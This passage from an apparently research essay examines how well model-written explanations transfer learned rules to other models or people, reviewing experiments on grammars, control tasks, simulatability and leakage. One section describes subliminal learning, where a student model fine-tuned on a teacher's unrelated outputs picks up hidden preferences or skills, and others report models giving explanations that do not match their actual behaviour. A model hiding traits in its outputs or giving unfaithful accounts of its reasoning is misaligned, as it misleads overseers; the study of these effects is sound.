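Language models can fail this check. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models complete made-up grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and asked whether strings of up to 50 symbols were valid. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. On the larger grammars, all of them, including OpenAI's o3, fell to nearly chance accuracy, even though the invalid strings were random and so relatively easy to spot. As the problems became harder, the models also tended to write less reasoning and to guess instead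 of working through the grammar.

Those tests date from April and May 2025, and current models probably do much better. They should easily handle Reber's 1967 grammar, which has ten arrows. But an experimenter who enlarges the grammar to challenge a strong source may make it too large for the recipient. Petty and colleagues note that the amount of reasoning needed grows with the size of the grammar, and faster than linearly with the length of the string. A recipient that has to answer immediately could therefore fail because it can't do enough reasoning.

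The check should also use strings as long as those in the real test. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could determine if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The instructions were to scan from left to right and change the answer to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The rule is very easy to understand, so the errors must have come from carrying it out.

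Other tasks show similar losses. *SciTaRC* (2026) tests models on questions about tables in scientific papers. Even with a perfect plan for each question, no model answered more than about 49 per cent correctly. For more than 65 per cent of the questions, Qwen-Coder failed with both its own plan and the perfect one. Switching to the perfect plan corrected its answer on only about 12 per cent. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* classifies 169 failures. In 100 of them the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong, and in none did the model ignore the plan.

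Replacing T in the retained share with E*, the recipient's score with the true rule, gives (E − B)/(E* − B). This ratio measures how much of the true rule's benefit to that recipient the explanation provides. It doesn't fully remove the effect of the recipient's weaknesses, because a complete rule can be harder to follow than an approximate one. A novice might score higher with "valid strings begin with T or P and end with S or V" than with a full table of states and arrows, and the ratio would then exceed 1. The true rule should therefore be written in plain sentences, as close as possible to the style of the source's text.

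### People with a nearly perfect rule

People can also lose much of a good rule's value. Stanley, Mathews, Buss and Kotler-Cope showed this in 1989 with two control tasks. In one, participants adjusted the workforce of a simulated sugar factory to keep production at a target. In the other, they adjusted their own friendliness to keep a simulated person "very friendly". Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, give the equation behind both tasks:

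P = 2W − P₁ + N

P is the new output and P₁ the previous one. W is the level the participant chooses, and N is random noise, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Inputs and outputs have 12 levels, and a trial counts as on target if the output is within one level of the target.

One group received the simple rule of choosing the level halfway between the current output and the target. The rule follows from setting P equal to the target and ignoring the noise, which gives W = (P₁ + target)/2. If the output is 5 and the target is 9, the rule gives a level of 7, and the next output before noise is 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. Another group instead studied 12 correct pairs of inputs and outputs. The table gives the average number of trials on target out of 10.

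| Group | Sugar factory | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 1.97 | 2.85 |
| Given the halfway rule | 4.00 | 5.91 |
| Given 12 correct examples | 4.63 | 5.33 |

The 5.91 is apparently the "60%" that Dienes and colleagues cite when they conclude that people could not have applied the rule systematically.

That conclusion seems right, but the comparison should be with about 83 per cent, not 100, because even perfect rule-following fails on some trials. When the output and the target are both odd or both even, the halfway point is a whole number, and following the rule always puts the next output on target. Otherwise the participant has to round, which puts the output one level off before the noise is added. A third of the time, the noise pushes it another level in the same direction and the trial fails. These two cases occur equally often in the long run, so perfect rule-following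 succeeds in (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6 of trials, or 8.3 out of 10.

With M = 8.3, the loss in following the rule, M − E, is 2.4 trials out of 10 for the simulated person and 4.3 for the factory. Perfect rule-following would have given a gain over the controls in both tasks, and people obtained about 56 per cent of that gain with the simulated person and 32 per cent with the factory. The rule and the equation were the same in both tasks, so the same text can have a very different M − E when only the story around the task changes. Slusarz and Sun assume that people bring relevant everyday experience to the task with the simulated person, which could explain the difference.

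The examples worked about as well as the rule. Perhaps people found it easier to recall a suitable pair than to calculate a halfway point on every trial. All groups could see the result of each choice, so their scores also reflect what they learned for themselves.

Stanley's group also used the teach-aloud procedure with yoked subjects. Dienes and Fahey report in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* that the instructions helped only if the learner had written them at least 40 trials after a sudden improvement. Novices used both the early and the late instructions, so the difference probably came from the text. Dienes and Fahey think that people learn the task by remembering what worked in particular situations. After training on the sugar factory task, their participants chose correctly for 26 per cent of the output levels they had met before and only 7 per cent of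 the new ones. A learner who has only remembered cases does not yet have even a partial rule to write down.

### Rules without their weights

Druhan and Mathews picked two learners at random from the teach-aloud experiments, translated their instructions into rules (104 for one learner and 144 for the other), and had a computer follow them. Typical rules were to choose strings that begin with SCT or strings that end in VV. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, note that most such instructions were to choose or avoid particular pairs or triples of letters in particular places.

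On each trial the program compared its rules with the five strings on offer. The strongest matching rules went through to a second round, where each made a bid:

bid = constant × (weighted strength + weighted specificity + weighted support)

A rule's strength reflects how well it has worked so far, its specificity is how much of the string it specifies, and its support is the number of rules that favour the same choice. The highest bid determined the program's choice.

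The program first ran without feedback on its choices and made about as many violations as the human yoked subjects. Druhan and Mathews then let it use feedback to strengthen rules that led to valid strings and weaken those that didn't, but it could not add or rewrite rules. After three runs through the trials, it did almost as well as the learners.

This suggests that the instructions contained the right cues but omitted their weights. Suppose one of the five strings begins with SCT and another ends in VV. A learner who has found the beginning more reliable will choose the first string, but a novice who has read both rules can't tell which matters more. This loss is part of T − M, because following the text more carefully wouldn't supply the missing weights.

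The evidence is suggestive but weak. It comes from two learners, and Druhan and Mathews report the scores only in a graph. They also tuned and tested the program on the same 600 trials. The program had more than a hundred adjustable strengths, so some of the improvement may reflect chance features of those trials. The comparison with the yoked subjects was also not quite even, because the program kept every earlier rule while the people had only the current instructions. They may have made up for the missing rules with their own judgement. Perruchet and colleagues add that even if certain rules are sufficient to produce a learner's performance, the learner may not have used them.

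A modern version could tune the strengths on one set of items and test the program on another. The tuned score indicates how well the cues could work with good weights, but it is not M, since feedback supplies information that isn't in the text. The experimenter should also ask the source to rank its rules and say which one wins when two conflict. If M rises when the program uses this ranking, the source could state the weights but had left them out. If only feedback helps, the source probably can't report them. Models may be able to report such weights, since the ones that Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned could partly report those behind their choices.

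### Models that state one rule and apply another

Recent work on visual puzzles shows that models can give a correct rule with a wrong answer, or a wrong rule with a correct answer. Each puzzle in the ConceptARC collection shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three models write both the rule and the resulting grid, then judged the rules by hand. The table shows how often each model succeeded when it saw the puzzles as images and could run Python code.

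| Model | Stated the intended rule | Produced the correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the image, which would make an answer wrong even when the rule was right. If such a model wrote rules for a recipient that could read the grids as text, the recipient might easily outscore it, which would put the retained share above 1.

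When the models received the grids as text, the opposite problem was common. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples through an unintended pattern. The figure for people was about 7 per cent, although the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct grids. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colour codes and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. A recipient who used this rule on another row would often be wrong. To detect such rules, the test should include items on which the intended rule and its likely substitutes give different answers.

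Those three models are now well behind the best. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on similar puzzles. The models had to write each rule as a Python program, so running the program applied the rule mechanically. In separate conversations, they had to judge whether pairs of grids followed the rule, create new pairs, and work backwards from an output to an input.

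Sometimes a model's program passed all of a puzzle's own examples, but the model still gave a wrong answer in one of these other tasks. The program agreed with the wrong answer in only 21.1 per cent of these cases, and in 17.1 per cent on a set of new puzzles. Most of the errors therefore did not come from the rule the model had written. The percentages don't show how often models with a correct program go wrong, because a program can agree with a wrong answer only if it is also wrong on that case.

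They also don't show that the models misapplied a rule they had in mind. Each conversation started with only the puzzle's examples, so a model may have worked out a different rule the second time. An experimenter could test this by putting the model's own program, or a plain-language version of it, back into the prompt. If the errors disappeared, that would suggest the model had been using a different rule, while any that remained would be failures to follow the rule it was given.

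## Ruling out other explanations for the recipient's gain

If recipients do better with an explanation than without it, the text caused the gain, but not necessarily by conveying the source's rules. A recipient can also learn from examples in the text, use answers it contains, or put more effort into the task because the prompt includes a page of instructions. Each of these possibilities needs its own control.

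| How a recipient can gain without the source's rules | Control |
|---|---|
| It learns from examples in the text | Remove the examples, and also test them alone |
| The text contains answers or test items | Write the test items after the explanation |
| The text names the topic or prompts more effort | Give an equally long text without rules |
| The rules are advice that anyone could give | Give rules from a source that never learned the task |
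| It learns from feedback during the test | Give no feedback |
| Training on the text passes on more than the text states | Train on the source's text about something else |

### Examples, leaked answers and general advice

Most of the gain from a text that looks like a set of rules can come from the examples in it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a grammar book for Kalamang, a language that models had not seen in training. They separated the book's translated sentences and words from its grammatical explanations and tested each part alone, scoring the model's translations out of 100 by their overlap with a correct translation.

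| Text in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations alone | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples alone | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations alone doubled the score in both directions, but adding them to the examples gained only 3.6 points in one direction and lost 0.3 in the other. The explanations and examples overlap, so an experimenter needs to test both. The result also depends on the task. When the model had to pick the original sentence over one with its words reordered, a description of the language's general grammatical features helped slightly more than the translated sentences did.

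Removing examples can also remove rules that appear only in those examples. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) guards against this by listing the essential content of each text and checking every rewritten version against the list. Two of the versions have the same target level of detail, but one adds a single worked example.

The easiest way to prevent leaked answers is to draw the test items after the source has finished writing. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can restrict what the source writes. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), the model that writes advice has access to the correct answer, so it is limited to a fixed list of general directives that name no entity, date or value. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) instead requires the writer to explain why each rule would still hold if every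 object in the environment had moved. Moving the objects and testing the recipient again is safer than relying on that explanation.

A text can also help without containing anything the source learned. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested instructions that told a model to treat its code as a hypothesis and try to refute it. With a very small model, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 34.8 to 56.7 per cent. The share was also 56.7 per cent with the section headings alone, and 54.3 per cent with an equally long text of ordinary good practice. Without these controls, we would have attributed the whole 22-point gain to the instructions' particular content, which contributed at most 2 or 3 points.

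The equally long text should be about the task. Irrelevant text can lower scores, as *Signal or Noise?* (2026) found for two models, and subtracting a lowered score makes the rules look better than they are. Rules borrowed from another task carry the same risk. In *EE-MCP* (2026), keyboard shortcuts for a code editor got into the advice for a web browser, and the agent used them. The general advice "Be efficient with tool usage" had no measurable effect. The best source of general advice is probably a copy of the source from before it learned the task, given the same request.

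Feedback could also explain the gain, mainly when the recipient is a person or an agent that acts over many steps. Mathews and colleagues withheld it from their yoked subjects. If a task can't run without feedback, as with the simulated sugar factory, every group should get the same feedback, and the first few trials are the best evidence of what the text contributed.

### One experiment with all the controls

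In an invented example, a source scores 90 per cent after learning a task, and an untaught recipient scores 50. With the source's explanation, the recipient scores 78, so the retained share is 28/40 = 0.70. The experimenter then notices that some test strings appear in the explanation, writes new strings, and tests fresh recipients on them. The source and the untaught recipient score the same on the new strings as on the old.

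| What the recipient gets | Score on new strings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| An equally long text about the task, without rules | 53 |
| Rules from a copy of the source that never learned the task | 56 |
| The examples from the explanation, alone | 62 |
| The explanation without its examples | 66 |
| The whole explanation | 74 |

Nobody gets feedback, and each question comes in a new conversation. The original gain of 28 points then splits into five parts:

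| Comparison | Points | Share of the source's lead | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 − 74 | 4 | 0.10 | Test strings in the explanation |
| 74 − 66 | 8 | 0.20 | Examples |
| 66 − 56 | 10 | 0.25 | Rules the source learned |
| 56 − 53 | 3 | 0.075 | Advice anyone could give |
| 53 − 50 | 3 | 0.075 | Length, topic and effort |

The share due to learned rules is therefore 0.25, not 0.70. This share depends slightly on the order of subtraction. The examples add 8 points to the rules but 12 points alone, because the two overlap. If the full effect of the examples is subtracted first, the rest of the text adds 74 − 62 = 12 points, or 0.30. That figure still includes general advice, so it is an upper limit on what the rules add to the examples.

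The untrained copy may guess the rules badly enough to mislead the recipient. If its text had lowered the recipient's score to 45, subtracting that score would have credited the learned rules with 21 points. The experimenter should subtract the score of the best rule-free control, which here would be 53.

With 200 strings per group and independent scores, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the 10-point difference for learned rules is only just distinguishable from chance. A smaller difference, such as 3 points, would need about 2,200 strings per group to reach two standard errors. An experimenter with a limited budget should probably keep the explanation without examples and the untrained copy's rules, and drop the rest.

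### Rulebooks for giving instructions to robots

A recent robotics experiment included a control of this kind, and it changed the result considerably. Some robots are controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can be very sensitive to wording. One turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

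Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, collected 5,453 pairs of a task and a phrasing, each with a score for how well the robot model did. For tasks they could simulate, the score was the success rate. For the others, it was how far the model's gripper movements differed from an expert's. Claude used this data to write rulebooks of 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Another model, the applier, then used a rulebook to rewrite each new instruction once before the robot moved. The robot model stayed the same.

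Watts and Cui compared three conditions on 12 simulated tasks set aside weeks before they gathered any evidence for the rulebooks. The robot received the original instruction, the applier's rewrite of it using one generic rule, or the same applier's rewrite using a rulebook. The table shows success rates with Claude as the applier. The last two columns are calculated from the relative improvements that Watts and Cui report.

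| Instructions | Original | Rewritten with a rulebook | Rewritten with one generic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 deliberately convoluted | 24.5% | 30.9% | 24.4% |
| 363 written by people | 23.0% | 28.0% | 25.2% |
| 186 natural ones written by a model | 26.0% | 31.3% | 29.9% |

Rewriting without the rulebook gave no improvement on the convoluted instructions, a bit less than half of the improvement seen with the rulebook on people's instructions, and about three-quarters on the model's. The rulebook's remaining advantage of 1.4 points on the model's instructions could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The rulebook seems about equally useful for all three sets only when compared with the original instructions.

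The rules also worked for models that had not written them. On people's instructions, the rulebook accounted for about half of the gain when Gemini applied it, and a bit more than a quarter when Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, applied it. On the convoluted instructions, it accounted for nearly all of the gain with both models.

Watts and Cui tested three kinds of rulebook, and these figures are for the one that did best on the test tasks, so they may be slightly too high. The control was a single generic rule, which is much shorter than a rulebook, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length. A stricter control would be a rulebook that Claude wrote from the same phrasings with their scores shuffled. It would have the same length and style, but nothing in it would come from how the robot behaved.

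A repeat with another robot model gives more direct evidence that particular rules caused the gain. Changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove" gained 45 points on the roughly 9 of 200 instructions that used those words, and changing "onto" to "on" and "into" to "in" gained 2.5 points on about 50. Any experimenter can check this by comparing the gain on items that a rule covers with the gain on items that no rule covers, since general encouragement should help with both.

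There is no retained share to calculate here, because Claude never controlled the robot and so had no score of its own.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A source that explains a single answer usually has that answer available as it writes, so drawing new test items doesn't prevent leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed an early correction for this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They measured simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, right or wrong, from its explanations. Their observer was T5, a small language model they trained to predict the output from the question, the explanation or both.

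An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. The score is then calculated in three steps:

1. Divide the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups.
2. In each group, subtract the observer's accuracy with only the question from its accuracy with the question and the explanation.
3. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

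In symbols, LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁)/2, where LAS₀ is the difference for the non-leaking group and LAS₁ the difference for the leaking group.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak (these figures are also invented). In the leaking group, the observer gets 63 outputs right without the explanation and all 90 with it, a gain of 0.30. In the other group, it gets 6 of 10 right without the explanation and 5 with it, a loss of 0.10. The overall gain is (95 − 69)/100 = 0.26, but the adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10.

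The correction made a big difference on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With one model's explanations, the observer predicted 93.7 per cent of the outputs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points, mainly because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 points on this task and 14.7 on commonsense questions.

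Equal weighting stops the leaking group from dominating the score, but it can give a handful of explanations half of the total weight. By the observer's test, about 97 per cent of the human explanations for the sentence task leaked, so the other 3 per cent determined half of the score. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined. The test also puts many harmless explanations in the leaking group, because an observer that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. An explanation whose reasoning is good enough to make the answer obvious is counted as leaking too.

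The adjustment doesn't reliably penalize empty explanations either. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested it on true-or-false questions. Texts that merely combined the question and its answer into a statement scored 0.131, while relevant facts collected by people scored 0.024. Their own method finds the words that give the answer away and trains the observer to ignore them. It gave the empty statements 0.043 and the facts 0.115.

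A simpler safeguard is to compare real explanations with a text that only leaks information. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the observer would need the explanations to know what the labels meant. They then added a fake explanation method that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real method. If a real explanation can't beat a text like that, its score is no evidence that it describes how the model works.

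### When the recipient trains on the explanations

So far the recipient has read the explanation in its prompt. An experimenter could also fine-tune the recipient on many explanations, and then the text can pass on things that nobody would find by reading it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

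1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Skills as well as preferences can pass to a student in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a text, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 97.6 per cent. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1 per cent, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to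 the same requests scored 26.6 per cent.

Those unrelated answers contained no rules, yet treating them as an explanation gives a retained share of (44.1 − 26.6)/(97.6 − 26.6) = 0.25. When Dubiński and colleagues restricted which of the models' weights could change, the student reached 59.8 per cent and the teacher 95.2, which gives a share of about 0.48 with the original model as the baseline. So a share of that size from training on real explanations would not show that the recipient had learned anything from the rules.

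The risk may be smaller for a skill the recipient lacks completely. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average. It learned part of the skill only when trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which an ordinary written explanation doesn't include.

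A fresh copy of the source model is the best default recipient when the recipient only reads the explanation, but it is also the recipient most exposed to subliminal learning if it trains on the explanation. A recipient with a different base model should be less exposed. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

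Using a different base model for the student reduces subliminal learning but doesn't eliminate it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted the runs in which a student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every control student. When the teacher and student were the same small model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from different model families, it happened in 14 per cent, with a median increase of 2.5 points. A large gain in an unrelated model is therefore good evidence that the stated rules produced it, but a gain of a few points is not.

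Another test is to paraphrase the explanation before training, as long as the source doesn't do the paraphrasing. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences about other subjects. Although the paraphrases passed checks that they kept the original meaning, a student trained on them chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

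The paraphraser should therefore be a model that comes from another family and has not learned the task. If the recipient gains much less from the paraphrase, the original wording may have carried a hidden signal, or the paraphrase may have lost some of the rules. To find out which, the experimenter can give both versions to recipients that only read them. If these recipients do equally well with either version, the paraphrase kept the rules.

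The most direct control is to follow the letter-counting experiment by training one copy of the original model on the source's explanations and another on the same amount of the source's writing about unrelated subjects. The difference between their scores is what the content of the explanations added. The second copy is needed even if subliminal learning seems unlikely, because the size of the effect is hard to predict. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues still found it after training all the weights of a smaller model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the effect was large for Qwen, smaller for Gemma and almost absent for Ministral.

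## Scoring explanations of single answers

People often ask a model to explain one particular answer rather than to give its rules for a whole task. Researchers usually score such an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers, including its mistakes. The retained share instead depends on whether the explanation helps someone do the task correctly.

An explanation can serve one purpose well and be useless for the other. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that the model Gemma-3-27B made about a short program containing a function, randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than max, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers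 renamed the two parameters a and b. Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly and then gave the wrong range, apparently because the names max and min suggested upper and lower limits.

Suppose someone explains Gemma's answer by writing that the names max and min misled it. A reader would then expect Gemma to make the error with the original names and answer correctly with a and b, and would be right about 26 + 29 = 55 of the 60 responses. But this explanation would not help a novice find the range of another function. A novice who follows Gemma's own arithmetic gets the range right whatever the parameters are called, but a reader who expects Gemma to follow it too will be right about only 4 + 29 = 33 of the 60 responses.

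### Predicting the answer to an altered question

The usual test of whether an explanation helps people predict a model is *counterfactual simulatability*. It has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter picks an altered question, similar to the first but different in some way that might change the answer.
3. A predictor, which can be a person or another model, reads the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. It predicts how the model will answer the altered question.
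4. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the altered question, and the experimenter checks both predictions against its answer.

For example, a model might diagnose a patient with heart disease and give the patient's age as a reason. The altered question describes a younger patient who is otherwise the same. If the explanation leads the predictor to expect a different diagnosis and the model changes its diagnosis, the prediction counts as right, even if the new diagnosis is medically wrong.

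The third step provides the baseline. Yanda Chen and colleagues, who developed the test for language models, measured predictors' accuracy only with the explanation. This credits the explanation even for answers the predictor could have guessed without it, for instance by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer.

The score also depends on the choice of altered question. In an example from Chen's group, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, one has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which was irrelevant to its first answer. A wrong prediction here is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the explanation.

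### Normalized simulatability gain

The most favourable recent results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the predictor makes 30 per cent fewer errors. This is the formula for the retained share with the source's score set to 1, because a model that always gave the same answer to the same question would predict itself perfectly.

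Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven public datasets. Six contain records about people, such as patients who may have diabetes or employees who may leave their jobs. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. A template turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question. For the altered question, the researchers used another real record that differed in at most two features, so the new description was always plausible. This gave 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions.

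The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Larger models explained themselves better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The kind of question mattered more than size, with an average gain of 42.8 per cent for diabetes and only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas.

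Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it made the car swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

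Most models also can't reach the top of the scale, because they don't always answer the same question in the same way. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by asking them each question many times and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always chose the model's most likely answer. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6 per cent out of a possible 77.8, and Gemma-3-27B had 34.9 out of a possible 91.0. As a fraction of the possible gain, Qwen scored 0.46 and Gemma 0.38, so Qwen's explanations look clearly better even though the published gains are almost equal.

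### A model's own explanation against another model's

An explanation might help a predictor only because it mentions sensible considerations that any competent model could have supplied. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used only the three best models from each family, and no predictor came from the same family as either explaining model.

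| Family of the model being predicted | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But the borrowed explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

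Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's workings that an outsider lacks. Some of the advantage could come from the private reasoning that many of these models write before they answer, but the Gemma models write none and still had an advantage. However, the advantage may not require a model to observe anything about itself. A model that gives unusual weight to age when it makes a diagnosis will probably also do so when asked for reasons, so its explanation would fit its behaviour better than another model's would.

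### People gain confidence more than accuracy

The gains were much smaller for human readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalized gain of about 5 per cent. If the roughly 700 predictions in each condition were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the true gain could easily be zero.

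People's confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Part of that increase may come from seeing each question a second time, but the explanations still seem to have made people much more confident in predictions that were barely better.

The volunteers also wrote down how they reached each prediction. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the altered question. Some explanations distracted them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from this that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer.

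The effect of the explanations also varied with how the question was altered. When the researchers added background facts to a question, explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points. When GPT-3.5 wrote the altered questions, explanations lowered accuracy by 2 points. For questions that reversed an assumption, people scored 36 per cent without the explanation and 40 per cent with it, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These differences are rough because there were only 100 predictions of each kind.

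Models that made the same sort of prediction appeared to gain far more from explanations, with accuracy rising by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. On one kind of alteration, the weaker model scored only 40.5 per cent without explanations, probably because not guessing counted as an error. Some of its improvement may come from guessing more often. The models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for human readers.

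### Reasons, reasoning and highlighted sentences

A model's stated reasons can also be compared with explanations that come from experiments on the model. One such method, *feature attribution*, changes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied it to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

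| What GPT-5-mini received | Gain for the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| The most influential words in the passage | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential part, reworded by a model into a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

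A single quoted sentence was about three to five times as useful as the explanation the model wrote when asked to justify its answer. Rewording the evidence to make it more fluent removed most of its usefulness.

The step-by-step reasoning did best, but mainly because it contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one successful case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included the fact that the passage didn't mention that office. GPT-5-mini only had to repeat this. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is meant to detect such cases, but giving the predictor another model's reasoning is a simpler check.

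### Training that helps weak predictors and misleads strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues built a harder test from unexpected behaviour like Gemma's error. An investigating model read responses to real users' prompts and picked out odd ones. It then edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A predictor read the original conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a change if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved by 15 or less. The edits that made no difference were hard to recognize because the investigator had selected only edits that might plausibly change the behaviour.

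The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did. The models' explanations did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

They then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the investigations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named particular edits that would change their behaviour, and were often wrong. These errors did little harm to weak predictors, but strong predictors could already judge many cases well from the conversation, and the explanations led them to change correct predictions to wrong ones.

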